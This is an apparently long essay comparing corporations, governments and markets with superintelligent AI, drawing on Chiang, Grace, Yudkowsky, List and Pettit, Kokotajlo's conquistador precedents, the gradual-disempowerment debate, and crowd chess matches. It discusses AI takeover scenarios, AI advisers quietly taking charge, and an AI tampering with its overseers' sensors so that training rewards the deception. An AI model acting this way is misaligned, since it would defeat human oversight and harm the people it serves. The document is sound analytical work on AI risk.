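Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, made the most widely discussed version of the comparison in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a few days before Stross's talk. Chiang (2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. He argues that technologists find this believable because they work in companies that behave the same way, growing exponentially and destroying competitors until they have a monopoly. For example, when Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

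According to Chiang, the strawberry-picking AI and the corporation both lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. The people who run a corporation presumably have this ability, but the market does not reward them for using it. Chiang also considers the internet almost entirely unregulated, which leaves little outside control. He finds it ironic that people hope to give AI systems good goals when society never managed to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good. He accepts that fears about AI are probably sincere but denies that they reflect a real threat. He worries far more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

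The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander agrees with much of the comparison, since he thinks corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers and will resemble each other in some ways. But in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander (2018) objects that a likeness between two things can't show that one of them will never exist. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in how it works, but nobody infers from this that stars are the real power plants and that fusion power is impossible. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) makes the same objection. He reads Chiang as arguing that only capitalism poses a real danger because capitalism exists today and superintelligence does not, and he objects that this conclusion doesn't follow.

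Alexander also rejects the psychological explanation, that Silicon Valley projects its own vices onto computers. The theory of AI risk came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. Anyone can also invent such an explanation for any belief, and Alexander offers one in which physicists believe in black holes because star physicists swallow all the money in a university. Even if Chiang were right about why Musk worries, the worry could still be justified.

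Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. Chiang was writing about capitalism, they said, and the claim that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons as AI doesn't imply that AI is safe. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, but Chiang does dismiss the threat from AI, for two reasons.

One objection is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that a superintelligence could take almost any form, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician who proves theorems too abstract for people to follow. A reader replied that if it could take a billion forms, only someone lacking imagination would think most of them safe. Another pointed out that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory would not stop a dangerous system in another.

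Chiang also argues that a really intelligent system would have the insight to see that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But his own example, the corporation, counts against this. Facebook, as Alexander observes, consists entirely of people who know that others enjoy meaningful offline relationships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. If a corporation full of people with insight can go on pursuing market share, then understanding what is good does not automatically change what a system pursues. This is the orthogonality thesis, and the corporation is better evidence for it than most thought experiments because the people in a corporation undoubtedly know what humans value.

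One reader suggested treating the two worries as a single problem. The most likely builders of a very powerful AI are companies that put money first, so making companies less single-minded would also reduce the danger from the AI they build.

### Organisations that buy their own improvements

A 2012 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the case for AI risk took shape, extended the comparison from goals to self-improvement. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* defines an organisation as a group of coordinated people together with the information technology they use. Such organisations have a great deal of optimisation power, and economists routinely model them as having preferences. They also hire analysts, buy software and computing power, and pay for AI research. On this view, many organisations are already more intelligent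 than a person and work to become more so. Anyone who accepts the usual argument about self-improving machines should then worry about organisations whose motives are very unlike human ones.

The post quotes a reply from Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. He defined superhuman intelligence as an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use to achieve their goals, including mathematics, social manipulation and composing music. Some organisations are better than people at particular things, such as digging oil wells, but he knew of none that was as good as people at everything. He added that organisations inherit their members' limits. They are not especially rational, and they rely on brains that have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

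The 2012 post answers that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so an oil company doesn't need to be able to write music. This seems right for judging whether an organisation is intelligent in some useful sense. It is less convincing for judging whether one is dangerous, because taking control from humanity would require many skills unrelated to oil, and an organisation that couldn't acquire them would fail. The post also points out that organisations think with computers as well as human brains, and that many own or rent warehouses full of them.

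Better machines make the organisation more capable, and perhaps more dangerous. But these gains are not evidence that people can form a far more powerful optimiser, just as a research community's invention of a fast artificial mind would not be.

The first commenter under the post objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and linked to an article on the physicist Geoffrey West's research, in which companies gain less from growth than cities do. Someone answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." A longer reply explained that under diminishing returns each additional unit of input adds less than the one before, but output can still grow rapidly. Suppose a company's output is proportional to the square root of its resources. Doubling its output requires four times the resources, but if its resources double every year, its output still grows by about 41% a year. This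 growth lasts as long as the resources keep doubling, and that doubling is harder to sustain for a company that needs people than for a program that can copy itself.

### Grace's substitution

Grace turned the comparison into a test of the argument for AI risk. If an argument has the same form as one whose conclusion is false, it has a gap somewhere, even if nobody can yet say where. Grace therefore went through the basic case line by line and wrote "corporation" wherever it had "AI system":

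1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If people build superhuman corporations with goals, the outcomes those corporations aim at will probably be about as bad as an empty universe.
3. If most such corporations have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it.

Most of the supporting reasons also apply to corporations. Grace's example of a goal that is useful at first and deadly later, "maximise company revenue", needs no change. She removes only the machine-learning claims that training may produce goal-directed systems unintentionally and that trained systems will generally end up with goals other than the ones their developers trained them to have. She says these pieces "don't seem integral".

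The rest of the argument also applies to corporations, and in her view this shows that it proves too much. Corporations cause real problems, but people do not generally regard them as a deadly threat to the species. The world already contains powerful systems that can do far more than any individual, pursue goals that only partly overlap with human ones, and seek power. People and other organisations have kept the resulting problems under control, "for some definition of 'under control'". If AI turns out similarly, the future may look much like the present.

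Grace expects defenders of the argument to point out differences between corporations and AI systems. Humans make up corporations and can rein them in to some extent, and corporations may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. She does not deny any of this, but she wants the argument for AI risk to state these conditions explicitly, so that readers can check whether AI systems will meet them.

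Grace's demand is reasonable, but one of the lines she strikes out matters more than she allows. In the original argument, the claim about training explains why an AI might have a goal that no human ever wanted. A corporation's goals come from founders, managers and shareholders, and they are recognisably human even when they are greedy. Without the claim about training, the second premise shows that profit differs from human welfare, which is true, but it falls far short of showing that the outcome would be as bad as an empty universe. The opacity of training is therefore one of the differences Grace asks for.

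Humanity's survival so far is also limited evidence, because no corporation has yet had a realistic chance of total power. Grace herself notes that society keeps most harmful people in line by making it in their interest to behave, and that incentives can probably control a smaller range of goals in more capable creatures. She imagines superintelligent AI systems trying to maximise Amazon's market share "within broad legality". In this scenario, people buy incredible amounts from Amazon, but murdering everyone never looks like the best strategy. That outcome depends on the law continuing to bind the systems.

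*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the EA Forum, argues that the governments of the United States and China are a better comparison than any company because they are much more powerful.

### The argument after repair

Two AI researchers took up Grace's demand. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, change two of her definitions. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective comes about, whether or not it has consistent preferences. And instead of asking whether an AI slightly more capable than the best human could take over, they ask what happens as people keep building more capable systems. With these changes, the argument runs roughly as follows:

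1. People will keep building more capable AI systems, because they want things that are very hard to achieve.
2. A system that reliably achieves what all of humanity currently can't must find new routes to its objective, and most of those routes include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.
3. Present methods of alignment are not good enough to rule out the harmful routes.
4. At some point the systems will be capable enough to disempower humanity.
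5. So unless alignment improves a great deal, continued development will probably end in an existential catastrophe.

Two considerations support the first step. Some objectives, such as preventing all disease, are hard in themselves, and others become harder through competition. For example, an AI that places advertisements well might win an election without being dangerous, but if the other party has one too, each side needs a system that can beat the opponent's.

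For the third step, Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. Everything looks fine to those people, so training rewards the tampering as much as it would reward real success. The reward is right in ordinary cases but completely wrong in one important case, whereas small errors spread evenly over all situations might do little harm.

This part of the repaired argument fits corporations well. Volkswagen programmed its engines to reduce emissions during official tests but not on the road. The cars appeared clean to regulators, and the company was rewarded as if they were. So the difficulty of rewarding good behaviour when one can observe only how it appears is not specific to machines.

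The fourth step fails for corporations, which, according to Jenner and Treutlein, have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation contains relatively few people. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000. A corporation could become dangerous if it were extremely well coordinated, but its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them takes considerable effort. Jenner and Treutlein add that economic competition might also lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though far more slowly than AI is likely to, if at all.

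A corporation can take control of a much larger society that is badly placed to resist, so small numbers are a weaker safeguard than they appear. The English East India Company, a trading corporation with its own army, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765 and went on to rule much of India, although its European staff were a tiny fraction of the population. It hired Indian soldiers and exploited divisions among Indian rulers. But stronger human organisations can bring such a firm to an end, and the British government took over the company's territories in 1858.

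The repair meets Grace's demand, because the argument now has a premise that AI systems may satisfy and present corporations do not. The conclusion now depends mostly on that premise, so someone can still reject it if they doubt that AI capabilities will keep growing, or expect human defences to grow as fast with the help of other AI systems. The argument excludes present corporations because they are limited in size and coordinate poorly, so it still implies that a human organisation that overcame both limits would be dangerous.

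### Comparing abilities and motives

Yudkowsky has compared corporations with a hypothetical paperclip maximiser. He divides "superintelligent" into separate abilities and asks whether corporations have each one. They far outperform any individual on work that splits into parallel parts, such as designing an airliner, but on other work they range from worse than a typical person to about as good as a very capable one. In 2010, for example, a company the size of Microsoft could have picked its strongest player for a game of Go, but it probably would not have played far above that person's level or beaten the world champion.

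| Property | Present corporations | Hypothetical paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought | No faster than their staff | Possibly much faster than people can react |
| Adding capacity | More people, who must talk to one another | A larger single mind, or copies that cooperate perfectly |
| Self-improvement | New procedures, with the same human brains | Changes to its own basic algorithms |
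| Accuracy of forecasts | Predictable errors, which outsiders can often spot | Potentially no errors that people can predict |
| Strategy | Often worse than that of the smartest employee | Potentially tactics that no human has imagined |
| Rivals | Other companies, governments and the public | Perhaps none, if a short lead grows quickly |
| Motive | A mixture of profit and the interests of members | Paperclips, at the cost of every human life |

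The entry on forecasts may have an exception. A few companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. With enough participants and money, these markets might produce forecasts that nobody could reliably improve on. Yudkowsky takes their rarity as a sign that corporations have little interest in thinking better. Managers may dislike them because the forecasts embarrass anyone who was overconfident. He adds that when companies do try to reform how they think, they usually end up with more bureaucracy.

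The column on corporations contains judgements about things that exist, which someone could check, although Yudkowsky offers examples instead of measurements. The entries for the paperclip maximiser describe what such a machine might be like. These entries can show that it is unsafe to draw reassurance about AI from corporations, but not that any actual AI will have those properties.

Yudkowsky accuses people of misusing the analogy in two ways. Some call corporations superintelligences and conclude that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations. He objects that they apply the word to an atypical case and then assume that all other cases share its features. Others say that corporations are the real danger, which he considers a change of subject unless they first show that superintelligent machines are harmless or very unlikely. The first objection applies to readers who treat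 Grace's comparison as proof of safety, but not to Grace, who asks only for the missing premises. The second applies to Brette and to part of what Chiang wrote. It does not apply to Stross's use of companies to predict how AI might develop, which should be judged by the accuracy of the predictions.

The main restraint on a corporation's motives is that its members have interests of their own. Tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, as Yudkowsky puts it, but their staff would still balk at a plan that turned everybody into paperclips. Companies seldom act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once, though Yudkowsky can imagine a board somehow manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that kills everyone, including the directors. Companies also do not pursue their own survival consistently, because executives are sometimes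 lazy even when competition is strong.

The members' interests also limit crime. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the benefit would go to shareholders, while the people who arranged it would risk prison. Brette, however, argues that a law is only a cost to a company, because a company can't go to prison, whereas a person may treat the law as a moral boundary. Suppose cheating on a test earns a company $100 million and regulators catch one cheat in ten. A company that maximises expected profit will cheat unless the fine exceeds $1 billion.

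But managers make the decision, and they can go to prison. In 2017 American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison for their part in the emissions fraud. The threat of prison did not prevent the fraud, but it gives every employee a personal reason to refuse to take part or to confess. A software agent without interests of its own would have no such reason.

How much protection this gives depends on who suffers and when. Employees have a strong reason to stop a plan that would kill them next week, but less reason to stop one that harms strangers, such as a tobacco company's customers, or one whose harm arrives slowly and falls on everybody. An engineer who helps an oil company drill in the Arctic adds a little to a danger that his grandchildren will share, but he receives his salary this month. So the fact that corporations consist of people is a good reason to expect that none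 of them will deliberately exterminate humanity, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will avoid contributing to a gradual disaster.

### Whether a corporation is one agent

The remaining difference on Grace's list is coherence. When a company "believes" its product is safe or "wants" a larger market, that belief or desire has to come from its members somehow, and the company can be inconsistent even if each member is consistent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in detail.

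Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product. They agree to launch only if it is safe (call this p) and customers will buy it (q). Each director has a consistent set of opinions, and the board decides every question by majority:

| | p: it is safe | q: customers will buy it | p and q: launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
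| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board now holds that the product is safe, that customers will buy it, and that these are not both true. No director holds this contradictory set of views. The board does because a different majority carries each vote: A and B on safety, A and C on sales, and B and C on the launch.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with another rule does not remove the problem. On questions connected in this way, no procedure can guarantee the board a complete and consistent set of judgements if it must also accept any consistent opinions the directors may have, give every director equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule.

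A board can avoid this by giving up one of the conditions. If it votes only on safety and sales and infers the decision from those votes, it will launch the product even though two of its three directors think it should not. If it votes only on the launch, it will reject the product without an agreed reason, because most directors think the product is safe and most think it would sell. Two sensible procedures can therefore produce opposite decisions from the same set of opinions, so whoever chooses the procedure decides the outcome.

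The result supports Grace's suggestion that corporations may not be coherent enough to act as single-minded optimisers. A large company makes thousands of connected decisions in separate departments, and usually nobody checks whether they are consistent. But the result also shows that a company can correct this incoherence. If its directors vote on premises and accept the conclusions that follow, the company will be consistent on those questions, and it may carry out plans that most of them oppose. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard some groups as agents in their own right, whose judgements can differ from their members'. Such a company would be more coherent than an ordinary one and less constrained by its members' scruples, so two of the differences that Grace lists would shrink.

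Most companies use a simpler remedy, abandoning equal weight and giving the chief executive the last word. The company's judgements can then be as consistent as the chief executive's own. But its strategy also depends on what one person can understand, so a company can become more coherent and still fail the best-member standard.

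## States and economies, with and without the need for people

Governments are more powerful than companies, so their record is a harder test of whether people can live safely alongside large organisations. The EA Forum reply to Grace illustrates this with an imaginary sister Earth where nobody has ever formed a group larger than a family. If its inhabitants asked whether larger organisations were dangerous, an answer that described only corporations would mislead them.

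### Nuclear weapons and famine

Nine governments together hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and false alarms have brought some of these weapons close to use. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman traces the error to sunlight that the satellites registered as rocket flames. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so nobody knows how close the Soviet Union came to firing.

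The deadliest famine on record followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that the Chinese government began in 1958 to industrialise the country within a few years. Local officials who feared punishment reported harvests much larger than the real ones. The state based its share of the grain on these reports, and villagers starved while the government went on exporting food. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimates about 36 million deaths in *Tombstone*, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimates at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). Some other estimates are much lower.

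An organisation made of ordinary people can therefore be extremely dangerous, even if hardly any of them want the outcome. But neither case involved great intelligence. Villagers knew how much grain they had, but the ministries that took it did not, so the Chinese state failed the best-member standard on the question that mattered most. In the Soviet case, one officer judged the evidence better than the system he operated. The danger came from the Chinese state's power to seize food and the size of the Soviet arsenal. Inventing the bomb took much more skill, but, like designing a good airliner, it is only weak evidence that people can form a far more powerful optimiser.

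The death tolls also don't show that governments are more reckless than companies, because governments run the largest projects of every kind, including the campaign that eradicated smallpox, a disease that killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. And companies have no nuclear weapons partly because governments would never let them keep any. But the record of governments does undermine the reassurance that people take from the record of companies. No government has yet ruled everybody or lasted forever, but the EA Forum reply treats it as plausible, though not probable, that new technology could let one do both.

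### Conquest by small forces

Governments do harm on this scale with enormous resources, but the East India Company's conquest of Bengal began with a small force.

At Plassey in Bengal, on 23 June 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 East India Company soldiers, most of them Indian, against around 50,000 under the Nawab, the province's ruler. Clive had secretly promised the throne to Mir Jafar, one of the Nawab's commanders, who kept his large force out of the battle. The Company won with fewer than thirty deaths on its side. Its treasury gained about £2.5 million, and Clive gained £234,000. Bengal's taxes later paid for more Indian soldiers, who conquered more land that could be taxed. By 1803 the Company's army had grown to nearly 200,000 men, according to the historian William Dalrymple in *The Anarchy* (2019).

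The East India Company's directors in London wanted trade and had not planned a conquest. Clive's intrigues in Bengal went well beyond trade. An organisation can therefore acquire an empire before its leaders have adopted the goal of ruling one.

In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, uses three conquerors to argue against the view that nobody can take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. He calls this picture of conflict simplistic in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized ports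 from which Portugal could dominate trade in the Indian Ocean.

Better weapons explain part of this success. But Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and sailed home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spanish did. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because Spain and Portugal had practised this kind of expedition for decades and their opponents had never faced one. If he is right, an AI system would not need miraculous technology to take over. A human faction with excellent AI advisers might defeat its rivals and only then realise that the advisers were in charge.

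One objection is that these forces were not small, since by Kokotajlo's own figure local allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Largely for this reason, the historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), treats the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered Mexico as a myth. Kokotajlo counts the allies as evidence for his view, since winning them over took diplomatic skill. That is fair, but the lesson then applies only where the target contains people who want to fight their own rulers and who misjudge what their new partners will do after the victory.

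Disease is another explanation. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, between Cortés's expulsion from the city and his final siege. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso. He adds that even if it destroyed 90% of a society's strength, an invader outnumbered a thousand to one would still be outnumbered a hundred to one. His critics reply that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because its chain of command also collapses. Kokotajlo responded to such objections with a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories of the conquests. Some readers also doubted that the invaders' technical advantage was modest, since the Aztecs and Incas had no steel and had never seen a cavalry charge.

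Kokotajlo denies that he picked only convenient cases. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that the same period would contain a third similar conquest, and then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. This is a better check than choosing all three with hindsight, but he was still searching for successes, and other attempts failed. About 300 men marched into Florida with Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and four survived. The East India Company attacked the Mughal Empire in 1686, while the empire was still strong, and by 1690 it had to beg for a pardon and pay compensation. It succeeded in Bengal seventy years later, when the empire was breaking up. So a modest advantage can be enough to defeat a divided opponent, but we can't tell from these cases how often it is.

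### Why rulers need people

After a conquest, the winners still had to live off the people they had conquered. The East India Company needed Bengal's farmers to pay taxes and its weavers to make cloth. This gave them only limited protection, because a ruler who depends on a working population can still withstand the loss of a great many of its members. When drought led to famine in 1769 and 1770, the Company kept up its tax demands, and estimates of the deaths range from about one million to ten million.

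Modern states and markets depend on people in several ways. Firms need workers, who can strike, and customers, who can buy elsewhere. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police who will follow orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The government had assembled a large force to stop them, but the security forces held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A state whose security forces never hesitated could have stopped the march.

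*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* tentatively explains how ordinary citizens gained so much leverage. Industry gathered large numbers of workers in cities, where they could organise, and governments came to rely on mass taxation and on the willingness of millions to fight. Citizens' refusal to cooperate therefore became a serious threat. Scholars disagree about which of these changes, if any, caused democracy, and the order of events differs from country to country. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that people whose cooperation matters are harder to ignore.

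Even this is only a tendency, and it has terrible exceptions. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, depended on forced agricultural labour, yet they caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million people in a population of about 8 million. They also ruined the country and lost it to a Vietnamese invasion in under four years. Their dependence on people did not prevent the killing, but it meant that the killing weakened the regime. A regime that could replace its victims with machines would not be weakened in this way.

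### Gradual disempowerment

The main account of what happens when this dependence ends comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also rely on human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably educated and somewhat willing. This reliance is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

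In the economy, the process begins when AI does a job more cheaply than a person. A firm that keeps its human staff out of kindness loses business to firms that replace theirs. As more firms switch, wages fall as a share of income, and workers' spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Managers also hand decisions to AI, because people decide more slowly and less well. Automated firms can then trade mostly with one another, in goods that people do not consume, such as chips, power stations and data.

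Suppose, using invented numbers, that people direct 90% of all spending, which grows by 2% a year, and automated firms direct the other 10% on their own expansion, which grows by 10% a year. After thirty years people spend 1.8 times as much as they did at the start, but direct only 48% of the total. After sixty years they are more than three times as rich and direct about 9%. They might be content for most of this time. The danger is that they would then depend on an economy that no longer needed them, in which automated firms could outbid them for land, energy and political influence.

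The state follows a similar course. If most tax revenue comes from automated firms, a government loses little when its citizens are poor or angry. If AI systems run its offices, police and army, there are no clerks to leak documents or soldiers to refuse to fire. Elections might continue, but officials would have less reason to respect the results. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state to be very effective by its own standards.

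AI changes culture because it can produce most of the news, songs, arguments and companionship that people receive. Ideas have always competed for human attention, and some that spread well were bad for the people who held them. But until now people had to invent these ideas and pass them on, which limited how quickly a harmful one could develop. AI systems could test vast numbers of variations and keep whatever holds attention best.

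Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Automated firms can fund lobbying, new laws can remove the remaining requirements for human staff, and people in a culture that AI has helped to form may regard these changes as progress. This process might start well before AI can replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that human workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If such a team works faster than unaided people, but its output reflects the assistant's values more than those of its human members, ordinary competition will spread the assistant's values.

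The danger in this account would come from markets and states, which are already optimisation processes, continuing to pursue profit, revenue and security after they no longer had reasons to look after people. The account also depends on a premise about machines, because employers can replace everyone only if capable workers are cheap to copy. But it does not require a hostile mind, or any individual program that wants power or even disobeys its owner.

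### Who would lose power

Critics have mostly disputed that last step. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that governments will care less about citizens whose labour has no value. He expects this to concentrate power in a few owners, executives and officials. He sees little reason to expect them to lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned. The leaders of two or three dominant countries and a few companies could presumably ask their AI advisers where events were heading and agree to change course.

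Kulveit replied that the people who nominally run a large institution often serve it. English kings once had real influence over customs duties and could spend the revenue. Britain's tax office still acts in the monarch's name, but the monarch does not control how the money is spent. Similarly, an AI system that faithfully served a government department might advance the department's interests and leave the minister with a ceremonial role. Davidson asked why ministers would not notice this and correct the system's goals.

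The history of monarchy supports both sides. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also mentions the English aristocracy in his interview with Robert Wiblin. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections but missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. They lost out gradually, and no one had to defeat them in battle. Kings rarely gave up power so quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, James II fled in 1688, and later monarchs knew what might happen if they resisted. One participant in the debate concluded that the precedent looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries followed by peaceful surrender in others.

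Another dispute is whether people could rely on property instead of work. If people own shares and AI systems invest for them, they could live well without working, and governments could tax automated firms to support everyone else. Competition might also push the earnings of AI systems down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. Defenders of the gradual account answer that some firms always earn more than their costs and build lasting advantages. They also regard ownership as fragile when it is a person's only support. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who has no wage to fall back on if she loses her pension. They would need protection from a state that no longer needed anything from them.

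Money may not protect people from cultural influence either. Kulveit gives the example of Elon Musk. Anonymous social media accounts can apparently affect his opinions, although he is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. Sceptics reply that human attention is limited. Even if 99% of AI-generated content favoured handing power to AI, the 1% that opposed it could be as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it.

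Much of the disagreement comes down to what "aligned" means. If an aligned system does whatever its operator asks, a general can ask for victory this year and get it, but create a dependence on AI that ruins his successors. A defender of the gradual account described leaders who accept a century of wealth and power knowing that their AI will take over afterwards. Anyone who refuses such a bargain may lose to a rival who accepts it. If an aligned system also looks after its operator's long-term interests, it would warn against the bargain. The operator would still have to listen, and political leaders already ignore a lot of sound advice. Davidson's objection is strongest when there are a few cautious leaders who trust one another, and much weaker when leaders are racing.

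### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that the gradual scenarios are a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but on his reading all of them make matters worse. He finds it implausible that a whole society would slide towards catastrophe without strikes, new political movements or serious conflict.

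People's expectations can also change the outcome. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail that they withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI will soon make workers powerless could cause an upheaval long before AI is able to do so. He calls such a break in social life a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive. It could lead some countries to restrict AI while others speed up its development, so he expects the future to branch in more ways than the gradual scenarios allow.

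This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment will happen smoothly or inevitably, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect a safe outcome. Strikes and mutinies work because somebody needs the strikers and the soldiers, and on the gradual account this need will shrink. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early on, when the harm is still small and fewer people feel it. A country that restricted AI might also fall behind one that did not, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect from military and economic competition. Major conflict between or within nuclear-armed states would be dangerous in itself.

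### Markets, bureaucracies and language models as one family

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also compare AI with states and markets, but they reach a calmer conclusion. Their 2023 Economist essay, *Behold the AI shoggoth*, starts from an internet joke that depicts language models as shoggoths, the shapeless monsters of a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft. They accept the comparison and add that people have long lived among such monsters. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), a note on the essay, Shalizi calls language models recent and still minor members of an older family that includes the market. All of them simplify and reuse the products of human minds.

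These systems resemble one another in how they handle information. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, which Farrell and Shalizi wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans, cites the economist Friedrich Hayek on prices. When the price of tin rises, every manufacturer has a reason to use less of it, and nobody has to know which mine has closed. Farrell and Shalizi call a summary like this price a coarse-graining, a description that drops most details to make something complicated manageable. Government statistics do this for a population, opinion polls for public opinion, and a language model for an enormous body of text.

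Every summary leaves something out, and the omission usually harms someone. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi's fullest statement of the view, a statistical model trained to do well on average does worse in rare situations. People in unusual circumstances are therefore likely to get poor results, and the model may give no sign of the problem. Bureaucracies have long had the same fault. The Chinese famine is an extreme example, since ministries acted on harvest figures that bore no relation to the amount of food in the villages.

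Farrell and Shalizi do not think that any of these systems has intentions. They think talk of superintelligent AI repeats the common mistake of treating the market or the nation as a single mind with its own plans. They date the real Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, which transformed human life through factories, offices and markets and was much messier than any prophecy. They expect AI to solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones, as earlier social technologies did, and want social scientists and computer scientists to study these effects together.

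Their argument is a useful corrective to stories in which a machine suddenly becomes conscious and starts to want things. It is a weaker answer to the general argument and the gradual account, since neither depends on intentions. Farrell and Shalizi describe markets and bureaucracies as regularly indifferent, and sometimes hostile, to the people in them. Their comparison is reassuring only if AI will be restrained in the ways that markets and bureaucracies have been. Those systems worked by coordinating people, who could slow them down or refuse to take part.

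A tax office that replaced most of its staff with AI would help to distinguish the two views. Farrell and Shalizi's account draws attention to the cases that the office's new categories fit badly, and to the officials, firms and citizens who would fight over them. Kulveit and colleagues' account raises the question of whether those fights would still change anything once the office no longer needed clerks to process its tax demands.

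## Groups against individuals at chess and puzzles

Several times since the 1990s, thousands of people have together played one side of a chess game against a single master. Chess is a serial task, so a crowd can't divide the game among its members. In every match in the table, members of the public voted on each move, and the crowd played the move with the most votes, even if it lacked a majority.

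| Master | Year | Size of the crowd | Official advisers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | 1999 | Over 50,000 | Four young experts | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2024 | 68,969 | Four coaches | Anand won in 24 moves |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2025 | Over 143,000 | Five coaches | Draw in 32 moves |
| Levy Rozman | 2025 | 225,054 | Two coaches | Rozman won in 41 moves |
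| Judit Polgar | 2026 | Over 77,000 | At least one coach | Polgar won in 27 moves |

Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, both use the 1999 game as evidence that people can't pool their intelligence at strategy. Yudkowsky does so in his comparison of corporations with superintelligences on the website Arbital. Neither cites any other match.

### Kasparov against the World

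Kasparov was the highest-rated player in the world in 1999. Microsoft, which hosted the game, wanted to avoid a one-sided result because Anatoly Karpov, another champion, had easily beaten a crowd of online voters in 1996. It recruited four strong players aged 14 to 19 to recommend moves, opened a forum for discussion, and allowed about two days for each pair of moves.

One of the advisers, the 15-year-old American women's champion Irina Krush, soon became the crowd's real organiser. For move 10 she found an idea that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it won 53% of the vote. She then maintained an analysis tree, a shared record of promising moves, likely replies and known refutations. The tree saved people from repeating one another's work and gave voters a detailed argument for the recommended move. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas, including the Russian grandmaster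 Alexander Khalifman, who won the International Chess Federation's world title during the game. From move 10 to move 50 the crowd played Krush's choice every time, even when the other three advisers all preferred something else.

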